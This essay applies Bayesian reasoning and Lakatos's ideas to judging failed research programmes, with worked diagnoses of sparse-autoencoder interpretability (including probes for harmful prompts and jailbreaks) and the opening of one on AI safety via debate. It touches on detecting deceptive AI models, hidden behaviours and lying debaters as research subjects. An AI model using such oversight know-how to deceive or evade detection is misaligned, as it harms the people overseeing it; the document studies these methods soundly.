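*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) applies the same kind of arithmetic to an episode from astronomy. The moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists saw the result as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the observations conflicted with the theory, but scientists treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment.

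Dorling thought scientists were rational to keep Newton's theory. He supposed that a typical scientist was 90 percent sure of the theory and 60 percent sure of an auxiliary assumption, that influences such as tidal friction were too small to affect the earth's rotation noticeably. After the conflict came to light, the scientist's confidence would be 89.7 percent in the theory and about 0.3 percent in the assumption. The assumption loses far more probability even if it starts out more probable than the theory. If the theory starts at 60 percent and the assumption at 90, the theory falls only to 56 and the assumption to about 7.

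Newton's theory lost so little credibility because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to predict that the moon was speeding up. Dorling estimated that only about 2 percent of the rivals, weighted by plausibility, would have predicted it. He thought social science is usually different, because it is easy to find plausible alternatives that predict the result the theory got wrong. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, while nearly every rival theory predicted that they would rise.

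A program's theory is in the same position as Marx's. Its main rival is the view that the activities have little effect, which predicts a disappointing result almost every time. Anyone who cites Newton as a reason to stay calm about a failed program overlooks this difference.

Some philosophers doubt that such calculations solve Duhem's problem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses (2001)* contends that the standard calculation begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, and proposes a different one. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996) describes the calculation as a strategy that its Bayesian supporters consider better than other answers. In a later article, Mayo argues that it doesn't show which hypothesis is to blame, and that scientists often find out by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. A funder can accept her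 argument and still use the arithmetic. The theory's probability ended at 0.12 in one case and 0.40 in the other because someone had checked the implementation, and no calculation can replace that check.

### When a wrong theory causes bad implementation

The example assumed that adequate implementation is equally likely whether the theory is right or wrong. That's often false, especially in research. Staff pursuing a wrong idea get confusing results, miss milestones and become discouraged, and the best of them leave first because they have other offers. An outsider then sees missed deadlines and a depleted team, and blames the management.

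Suppose that implementation is adequate in 65 percent of programs whose theory is right and 40 percent of those whose theory is wrong. If the probability that the theory is right is still 0.40, implementation is adequate in half of all programs, as before.

| What the funder knows | Chance the theory is right, if implementation is independent of it | Chance the theory is right, if wrong theories are harder to implement |
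|---|---|---|
| The program failed | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| It failed with adequate implementation | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| It failed with inadequate implementation | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The theory now loses some support even when the program was badly implemented. The drop from 0.40 to 0.28 comes entirely from the bad implementation, which is now evidence against the theory, and the program's final failure adds nothing to it. If the program ran smoothly and still failed, the theory does slightly better than before, because running smoothly was mild evidence for it.

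How large this correction should be depends on why the implementation was bad. If three researchers left because the grant arrived eight months late, their departure is no evidence about the idea, but it probably is if they left after a year of flat results. Funders can ask former staff why they left, though tact or bitterness toward old colleagues may skew the answers. Bad implementation can also be evidence for a theory. If the correct approach to a problem is harder to carry out than the tempting wrong ones, bad implementation is more common among right theories.

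A careless definition of adequate implementation can make the dependence total. For example, a grant agreement might list "build a detector that is 95 percent accurate" among the activities the team must complete. The detector's accuracy is the intermediate variable, so counting it as part of delivery is the same mistake as counting patients' eating habits as fidelity at the obesity clinic.

### Which rescues to accept

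A rescue is an explanation that someone adds to protect a theory after a failure. The most common one is "It was badly implemented", which may be true. Psychologists tend to regard this resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in reasoning, but Gershman (2019) notes that added assumptions can also lead to discoveries, such as that of Neptune.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when it is legitimate to rescue a theory that has failed a test. He started from the observation that good scientists often keep such theories. If the earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus claimed in 1543, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries, but it was too small for their telescopes to detect until 1838. This was a measurement failure, and those who accepted Copernicus's theory in the meantime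 were right to do so.

Lakatos, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, divided a theory into a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that connect the core to observations. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the belt, which produces a new version of the theory. Lakatos called the series of versions a "research programme", which may span many grants and teams, and he judged the series rather than any one version. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something new and surprising and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep turning out false. Adding Neptune was a progressive change, because astronomers calculated the planet's position and then found it. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism.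 When workers in capitalist countries got richer, its defenders added a theory of imperialism to explain this, and they made similar additions after each later surprise.

For the lab that wants to catch deceptive AI models, the core is the claim that a model's internal activity differs detectably when it lies. The belt includes the detector's design, the model's size and the planted lies used for training. Suppose the detector fails and the team says the planted lies were too crude. That explanation predicts that a detector trained on subtler lies will catch more of the withheld lies. If it does, the rescue was progressive. If it doesn't, and the team next blames the model's size and then the choice of layer without any of these explanations making a successful prediction, the agenda is degenerating.

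The Bangladeshi migration loans are a mixed case. The claim that loan officers had favoured people who would have travelled anyway implied a prediction about who would remember an offer, and the survey confirmed it. The researchers' separate explanation for the new districts, geography, has not yet led to a successful prediction. Similarly, the reply that the WASH trials were "too weak" will be progressive only if someone reduces contamination further and children then grow taller.

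Lakatos's standard is lenient. Mayo notes that he conceded that people can defend any hard core "progressively" in this way. A successful rescue doesn't prove the core true either, since Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune but was still false. Lakatos also often insisted that a degenerating series can recover, so a funder can't decide when to stop paying for an agenda just by judging it degenerating. That decision also depends on what another attempt would cost.

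### What a claim of bad implementation should have to pass

A funder can ask for more than Lakatos did, because the claim that a program was badly implemented is about events that somebody witnessed. The tests below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. The claim names a specific defect. "We had staffing problems" is too vague to check. "Two of our three engineers left in March, before we had run the central experiment" can be checked against the payroll.
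2. Somebody recorded the defect before the result came in. A complaint in a quarterly report is better evidence than one that first appears in the final report.
3. The defect was large enough to cause the failure. If an obesity clinic cancelled 2 of its 12 sessions, and its designers expected half a kilo per session, patients should have lost 5 kilos instead of 6. If they lost nothing, the cancelled sessions aren't the reason.
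4. Results were better where the defect was absent. If 5 clinics out of 20 held every session, their patients should have done better, measured against their own comparison groups.
5. The team would not have accepted a success from the same experiment. If it had a press release ready, it regarded the experiment as a fair test.
6. The team states what it will conclude if the program fails again after the repair.

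The last test comes from Karl Popper, whose ideas Lakatos was revising. As Lakatos summarised it, Popper thought intellectual honesty meant specifying in advance the conditions under which you would give up your position. Lakatos considered Popper's standards too strict for working scientists, who would have had to abandon Newton's theory because of Mercury's orbit. But a grant has an end date, and a team that won't name any result that would change its mind is asking the funder to pay indefinitely.

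A claim that fails the third test is wrong, and the funder can ignore it. Failing the second is less serious because many honest teams keep poor records, and a discriminating test may then be the only way to find out whether the claim is true. Critics should have to meet a similar standard. Someone who says that an agenda "had its chance" should be able to identify the central experiment and who checked that the tools worked.

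### The objection that the distinction collapses

Some critics would say the distinction between theory failure and implementation failure isn't worth this effort because it doesn't hold in real organizations. In their view, an idea that no real organization can carry out is deficient, and it makes little sense to call it a sound theory badly implemented.

Chatterjee and colleagues reviewed a study that supports this objection. Researchers randomly assigned newly hospitalized patients with schizophrenia to home care with drugs, home care with placebos, or the usual hospital treatment. Nurses brought the home-care patients their medication, weekly at first and less often later. After two and a half years, 77 percent of the home-care patients on drugs had stayed out of hospital, compared with 34 percent of those on placebos. When the experiment ended, the nurses stopped visiting and the patients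 had to rely on outpatient clinics. Five years later, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many patients returned to hospital. The researchers blamed the clinics, which were run on the assumption that patients would be rational, responsible and interested in getting better.

The clinics' failure counts against the theory behind moving patients out of hospital and into their care, because that policy assumed the clinics could look after them. The theory was wrong even though supervised medication at home had worked. Anyone who proposes a program should therefore write down, as part of the theory, who will deliver it and at what cost. If a program is designed for ordinary clinics and they can't deliver it, the theory has failed, but if it is designed for visiting nurses and the health department never hires any, the implementation has failed.

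One organization's failure also doesn't show that no organization could succeed. Contract teachers produced no gains under the Kenyan ministry but did under World Vision. Feasibility changes over time. A method that needs a hundred times more compute than anyone will spend on it today may become practical in a few years, but a method that would fail even with unlimited compute won't. A funder with one available team and a fixed deadline may decide to stop in either case, but other funders, and the same funder five years later, need to know whether the theory or the implementation failed.

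The worked example partly supports the objection that Chatterjee and colleagues raised to Suchman's diagram, since failure alone lowered the theory's probability from 0.40 to 0.29. But the distinction between theory failure and implementation failure would collapse only if knowing about the implementation made no further difference. In the example, the probability after failure is either 0.12 or 0.40, depending on the implementation.

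They relied most on repeated failure as evidence against a theory. One of their cases was community development corporations, which offered poor city neighbourhoods seed money, management help and technical skill to try to start economic growth. Evaluations found that the corporations had not produced it. The paper argued that if practically all of them had failed, inadequate programming was unlikely to be the reason, and the program was more likely wrong to assume that people everywhere will pursue profit once they have the means.

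If a second program with the same theory also fails, and the quality of its implementation was independent of the first's, the probability that the theory is right falls from 0.29 to 0.20. A third such failure lowers it to 0.13. Together, the three count against the theory roughly as much as one failure of a well-implemented program, even if the funder doesn't know whether any of them was well run. But if the programs were all adequately or all inadequately implemented, because they used the same manual or had the same small budget, the probability is 0.25 after three failures and won't fall below that however many more follow. Each new failure mainly makes it more likely that the programs share a defect.

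Chatterjee and colleagues anticipated the objection that implementation varies. They answered that some programs had been fairly consistent, that results were still uniformly modest, and that different measuring instruments gave similar findings. This is a reasonable answer to someone who blames the instruments, but a weaker one about implementation, because a program can be consistently too weak. They also thought that Head Start's assumptions were probably faulty as well as its programming, and suggested that early education might not raise achievement at all. Eleven years later, Rossi reported that Head Start was starting to show some benefits.

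### Method, agenda or whole approach

People who argue about whether a failure refuted "the idea" often mean different ideas, some broader than others. The lab's work on deceptive models involves claims at three levels.

| Level | Claim | What would count heavily against it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | This detector catches lies in models of this size | It misses most withheld lies after passing its checks on known ones |
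| Agenda | Some detector can read deception from a model's internal activity | Several well-run detectors of different designs fail, or a direct test finds no readable difference between lying and honest answers |
| Whole approach | Examining the inside of models makes them safer to use | Accurate detectors exist and developers use them, but the models cause as much harm as before |

A failure counts most against the claim it tested and less against the broader claims behind it. Suppose the funder gives the agenda a 0.80 chance of being right, and any particular method a 0.50 chance of working if the agenda is right. The method's chance of working starts at 0.40, as in the worked example. A failure with adequate implementation lowers that chance to 0.12, but lowers the agenda's chance of being right only to 0.71. If two more methods of different design also fail with adequate implementation,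 the agenda's chance falls to 0.47. This assumes that the methods were really different, because three versions of one detector are closer to a single attempt.

The verdict on a failed method should be a specific claim, such as "detectors of this design don't work on models of this size", and anyone who wants a broader verdict should say which further tests support it. Critics often treat the failure of one method as the end of the whole approach. Supporters often say that the approach is still promising, which may be true but is no reason to give the same method more money.

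Some tests, such as the study of weight-loss surgery, bear directly on the whole agenda because they check an assumption that every method shares. If that study found no benefit to the heart, the result would count against every clinic that tries to prevent heart attacks through weight loss, even those whose patients do lose weight.

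## Worked diagnosis: sparse autoencoders in interpretability research

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how AI models work inside, announced that it would work less on sparse autoencoders, the method it had spent most of 2024 on. The case suits a worked diagnosis because the team published the disappointing experiment, the repairs it tried and a list of competing explanations. Other researchers have since run tests relevant to most of those explanations.

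### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. To explain this, the superposition hypothesis supposes that the model handles more concepts than there are numbers in the list. It supposes that the model represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list, and adds together the patterns of the few concepts present. On a word in a French contract, the activations might be roughly 3 times the pattern for legal language plus 2 times the pattern for French.

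A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo that addition. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *Wz* + *b*, where each column of *W* is a learned pattern. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries of *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *z*, together with its pattern, is a feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They work out what a feature means afterwards by looking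 at the texts that activate it.

A linear probe is much simpler. It is a weighted sum of the activations, trained on labelled examples to detect a property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a crime. A dense probe uses all the activations, while a sparse probe uses a handful of an autoencoder's features. Probes can find only properties that someone has labelled, but an autoencoder might find a concept nobody thought to look for, which was a large part of its appeal for safety work.

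### The agenda's causal chain

The property link of this agenda needs splitting into three steps, which gives a chain of six:

1. The delivery link holds if researchers train autoencoders on the models that matter, with suitable data.
2. The representation link holds if models really do store concepts as directions, with few active at once.
3. The learning link holds if training for accurate and sparse rebuilding finds those directions.
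4. The usefulness link holds if the features let people do something that cheaper tools can't do as well, such as detecting a concept, steering the model's output or discovering an unexpected behaviour.
5. The adoption link holds if developers use the features to check their systems.
6. The risk link holds if those systems are safer for it.

The intermediate variable is a set of features that match the model's own concepts. Nobody can measure this directly in a real language model, because nobody has a list of its concepts. As a proxy, researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations at a given level of sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on why the DeepMind team changed course, Neel Nanda described early 2024 as an effort to improve mediocre metrics of this kind without knowing whether the technique was useful. He said, "I honestly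 don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024."

### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In their 2025 write-up, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should make something possible now. The researchers wanted a task that other people cared about and that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contain a jailbreak (text meant to get round a model's refusals).

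The researchers expected a sparse probe to generalise better than a dense one to unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less room to do this.

The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained them on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks and wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words in the text. The out-of-distribution test, on material unlike the training data, used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless wrappings. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution.

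The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single feature could not fit the training set. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted it and did well on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to do better.

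The dense probe's score was already at the maximum, so an autoencoder could at best tie it. This was therefore a poor test of whether autoencoders can beat probes on a harder task. It was still a fair test of the team's more modest standard, which counted coming close to the baseline in a different way as a success.

### What the follow-up experiments diagnosed

The team first suspected its autoencoders. It had trained the ones for the chat model on ordinary text formatted to look like user prompts, without any of the model's conversations. If harmful intent appears mostly in chat, those autoencoders might never have learned the relevant features. This is a claim of implementation failure with a specific defect, so the team could test it by fixing the defect. It trained new autoencoders on chat data and also adapted the old ones with a little chat data, which worked about as well. The repair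 closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

So the defect was real but too small to explain the result. Further variations, such as resetting some of the features before the extra training or adding the probing prompts to the training mix, made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may have been too noisy to show small gains.

The researchers then replaced the sparse probe, which might have been at fault, with a dense probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. On familiar prompts, this probe scored only about 0.002 below one trained on the original activations. Out of distribution, it scored 0.048 lower with the old autoencoders and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained ones. The autoencoder was therefore discarding information about harmful intent before any sparse probe selected features. Chat training recovered only about a fifth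 of this loss, and it may have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer features.

The autoencoders had also helped the dense probe they were being compared with. While looking at which features best separated the two training datasets, Smith and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers cleaned the data before training both kinds of probe on it, which reduced the contrast between the two. The dense probe might have generalised less well without the clean-up, though they thought they could have found the problem another way given more time.

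### The team's own rival explanations

Smith and colleagues wrote that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues" in autoencoders. They gave four explanations for the sparse probes' failure, each with different predictions, and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect autoencoder would need many features | Theory failure at the usefulness link |
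| The autoencoder learned the relevant concepts imprecisely | Better training improves sparse probes | A fixable fault at the learning link |
| The autoencoder missed some relevant concepts | Dense probes on the rebuilt activations also do worse | A fixable fault at the learning link |
| The autoencoder learned accidental patterns as readily as real ones | Removing the accidental features restores performance | A fault in choosing features |

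The loss of information in the rebuilt activations fits the third explanation. The first can't account for it, since a perfect autoencoder would lose nothing, but it could still be a second cause of the disappointing results. The label "fixable" is also generous, because nobody had shown that an affordable change in training would recover the missing concepts.

The team was also no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data, as its test had assumed. One reader of the post pointed out that if the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's, a good autoencoder will find the model's concept and do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would be a better test of the learning link, because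 the right answer would depend on the model's concepts rather than the labellers'.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Results from one task on one layer of one model can mislead, and a parallel study tested far more. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for probes, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one statement followed from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders built by a different group.

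Their comparison simulated a practitioner choosing among tools. For each task they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, picked the best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Then they added sparse probes and repeated the choice. If autoencoders are useful, the second score should be higher on average. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

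The researchers had expected sparse probes to help most where data are poor, so they also tested them with as few as 2 training examples, with one class as rare as 5 percent, and with up to half of the labels flipped. Sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than the sparse probe.

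In one of those eight, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it responded to the English words but not the French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether accidental features caused the drop on unfamiliar data. They had another AI model rank eight features by relevance on each of three tasks, then removed the least relevant. This helped on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the drop was much larger. So the fourth explanation in the table accounts for little of the trouble on these tasks, and imprecise learning accounts for more.

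Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an Anthropic finding that sparse probes slightly outperformed dense ones at detecting misuse of biology. That comparison used information pooled from every word of the prompt. When they pooled features in the same way on 60 of their own tasks, sparse probes beat a baseline that used only the last word on 19.6 percent of tasks, up from 2.2 percent. The figure dropped to 8.7 percent when they gave the baseline a better way of pooling, so much of the apparent gain had come from a weak baseline.

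Finally, they compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity, which is the proxy researchers had been trying to improve. Probing scores also rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread between individual autoencoders, so better reconstruction had not clearly improved performance on the task.

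The DeepMind and Kantamneni studies are only partly independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both, and both studies relied mainly on DeepMind's own autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, so a fault in those autoencoders would affect both. Using a single layer also puts sparse probes at a disadvantage if the model represents some concepts more cleanly at other layers, because a dense probe can combine many weak signals. The repetition on Llama reduces the concern about faulty autoencoders but not the concern about using a single layer.

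### Steering and unlearning

The DeepMind team called its probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. Negative results on other uses also influenced the team. In unlearning, where researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, Farrell and colleagues found in 2024 that suppressing features related to bioweapons worked less well than existing methods. In steering, where researchers turn a feature up to change what the model writes, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, AxBench, showed that simple baselines beat autoencoders and that prompting beat every other method tested.

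Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the AxBench comparison was partly an implementation failure. Steering a model towards a topic such as baseball requires knowing which feature represents it, and Wu and colleagues had relied on labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only features that seemed able to affect the output. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, where Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. With these changes, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference method, which retrains a small part of the model, but still performed worse than prompting.

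This is good evidence that labelling was a weak part of the earlier system, and the researchers kept one layer and several forums out of their tuning as a check. But their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so a user may not find the concept they want to steer towards.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an assumption behind most steering work, that easily interpreted features are also good for controlling the model. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models. Among the features that steered best, the relation between interpretability and usefulness for steering disappeared and sometimes turned negative. Someone who wants control can therefore choose features by their effect on the output. But the finding weakens the hope that understanding a model would be the way to control it.

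*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that most such comparisons change several things at once. In one benchmark for controlling the language a model answers in, steering with a direction computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for steering through an autoencoder. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the whole reason for the gap. The survey proposes crossing the choices, so that every set of features or directions gets the same selection rule, controller and tuning budget. It also describes an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model didn't normally use, which shows that an edit can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

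### Tests with known answers

In a real model, nobody can tell whether the autoencoder has found the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 invented concept directions, with about 20 active at a time, so the representation link held by construction. They also gave each autoencoder the correct feature count and sparsity, making the test about as favourable as possible.

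When every concept was equally common, TopK, an autoencoder design that keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 99.9 percent of the concepts. Three other leading designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

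This is the clearest evidence on the learning link. These autoencoders rebuilt activations accurately from a few features without finding the true concepts, so doing this doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found them. TopK's success in the easy case shows that the design matters, so a better design might also work better on rare concepts. The invented concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make the problem harder.

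They then ran a check that any funder could ask for, using real activations to compare fully trained autoencoders with ones whose patterns had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

Calling the patterns "random" slightly overstates the restriction, because each could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any chosen direction, while an untouched random pattern would have a similarity near zero. Versions with fully frozen patterns did worse on some measures, explaining 58 percent of the variation against 85 percent, but matched the trained version on probing in at least one setting.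 Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, since a score that barely differs between a trained autoencoder and a mostly random one is weak evidence for or against the method.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the same weakness in the benchmarks. He audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. On two of them, scores could fall as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. When he compared four similar variants of one design, the best-scoring variant was different in each of three training runs on several measures. For the type of probing that Korznikov and colleagues used, he estimated that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, so their gap of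 0.03 is near the limit of what the benchmark can detect.

This is measurement failure across a field. Some reported improvements in autoencoders were probably due to chance, and some real ones may have gone unnoticed. The most reliable measure in the audit was built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets and separated very different designs well. This makes their finding that eight designs brought little improvement more credible than most.

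Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, attribute autoencoders' failures on new combinations of concepts to the learned set of patterns rather than to the step that reads concepts off the activations. They consider learning a better set an open problem, so their diagnosis does not refute the basic idea. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts known failures by which assumption of autoencoders they violate. The method assumes that concepts are linear, that each needs only one direction, that few are active at once, that each sits within a single layer, and that the activations determine one correct answer. The failure of any one of these assumptions would undermine autoencoders without refuting superposition.

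### The case for continuing

Defenders of autoencoders mostly argue that they are useful for discovery, where nobody knows beforehand what to look for. The question-mark feature is a small example, and Kantamneni and colleagues found others. One feature conflicted with the official labels in a well-known grammar dataset on sentences that turned out to be ungrammatical, and a panel of three language models judged about 25 percent of the labels wrong. Another feature revealed that, in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. In both cases the researchers later found the same problem with an ordinary probe, though the autoencoder had made it easier to notice.

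Sam Marks gave a different defence in reply to the DeepMind post. He thought most of the value lay in cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. His group had worked on a classifier of professions that had learned to use gender as a clue, and had used features to remove that clue without any examples labelled by gender alone. He acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting words also performed well on this task, which made him less confident that the approach would work on harder ones. He also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should revise their expectations substantially.

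Training improvements give some grounds for hope. Earlier autoencoders suffered from absorption, where a specialised feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with L, for example, might not activate on "lion" because a feature for lions does so instead. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested sets of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without the larger sets, and Smith and colleagues thought they had made substantial progress on absorption. But the Matryoshka design was the newest of the eight in the probing comparison, which showed no significant gain, and one of the three designs that recovered few invented concepts. It reduced absorption but has not yet shown an effect further along the chain. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* reports a 2026 pilot of another training change, meant to preserve information that probes can read.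 The change produced no gain on 113 probing tasks, though the test used only one pair of autoencoders on a very small model.

*AuditBench* (2026) also tested discovery directly, by giving an AI agent various tools and measuring how often it identified behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, and tools that used only the models' outputs did best. This counts against autoencoders as an auditing aid for such an agent, though a human expert with more time might use them better.

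### What DeepMind stopped and what it kept

The team deprioritised research on understanding and improving autoencoders, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the research if there was significant progress on their core problems. It planned instead to compare versions of a model, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described a wider shift, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team could measure progress with proxy tasks.

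Others kept working on sparse autoencoders, as the 2026 papers show. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga called the loss of interest an overcorrection.

### A verdict for each link

| Link | Verdict | Result that would settle or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Held, after an implementation failure in the chat data that the team partly repaired | None needed for the models tested |
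| Representation | Undetermined | Whether one direction per concept can rebuild the activations of a model whose concepts are known, such as one trained on a board game |
| Learning | Theory failure for the claim that accurate, sparse rebuilding is enough; undetermined for other training methods | A design that recovers most invented concepts, rare ones included, and clearly beats frozen random patterns on real models |
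| Usefulness for detecting a labelled concept | Theory failure | Sparse probes that raise the best baseline's score across the 113 tasks, with another team's autoencoders and a choice of layers |
| Usefulness for steering | Partly implementation failure, in labelling features; otherwise undetermined | A comparison in which features and directly computed directions get the same selection rule, controller and tuning budget |
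| Usefulness for discovery | Undetermined, with the evidence so far unfavourable | A blind audit in which people with and without autoencoders search for hidden behaviours at equal cost |
| Adoption and risk | Untested | Nothing yet, since both depend on the usefulness link |

The case for theory failure is strongest for detection. Better autoencoders would probably have narrowed the gap, but an autoencoder can only rearrange or lose the information in the activations, so a probe trained directly on those activations starts with an advantage when people already have good labels. The original theory was that readable features would outweigh this advantage when data were scarce, mislabelled or unfamiliar. Kantamneni and colleagues tested all three conditions and found no such benefit on average. They also noted that even a list of the model's true concepts might have given a probe only a mild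 advantage, which is another reason to blame this part of the theory rather than the quality of the autoencoders.

That argument doesn't apply to discovery, where there are no labels to train a probe on, so the probing results don't settle the question for the whole agenda. But the claim that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery is narrower than the one that drew most of the investment.

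## Worked diagnosis: AI safety via debate

Interpretability researchers built several generations of autoencoders before they had good evidence about whether the features were useful. The researchers behind AI safety via debate tested their idea much earlier in their program, using people in place of AI models that did not yet exist. By the end of 2020 they had found a fault in the theory, and others have since tried to repair it.

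Developers train language models partly by having people rate the answers, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game as a remedy. Two AI agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, people can use the model's answer without holding a debate.

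"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow these arguments, not come up with them.

### What the proposal assumed

Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They supported the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. A game about prime numbers illustrates the analogy.

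There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and claims 95 below 500 and 75 above. Bob knows that the second figure should be 73, so he challenges that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Alice loses the game for lying about the whole range, although the judge has only done some addition and tested whether one number is prime.

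Irving and colleagues proved that such debates could in principle let a judge of modest ability settle a very large class of problems. But Bob wins only if he knows which half contains the lie, and the theorem guarantees that he does by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Their first experiment didn't test that assumption. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. Both agents could see the whole image and neither could fake a pixel, so refuting a lie was easy.

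The intermediate variable in this agenda's causal chain is an advantage for honesty, meaning that under the debate's rules, an honest debater reliably beats a dishonest one before a judge who knows less than either.

### Repairing the rules

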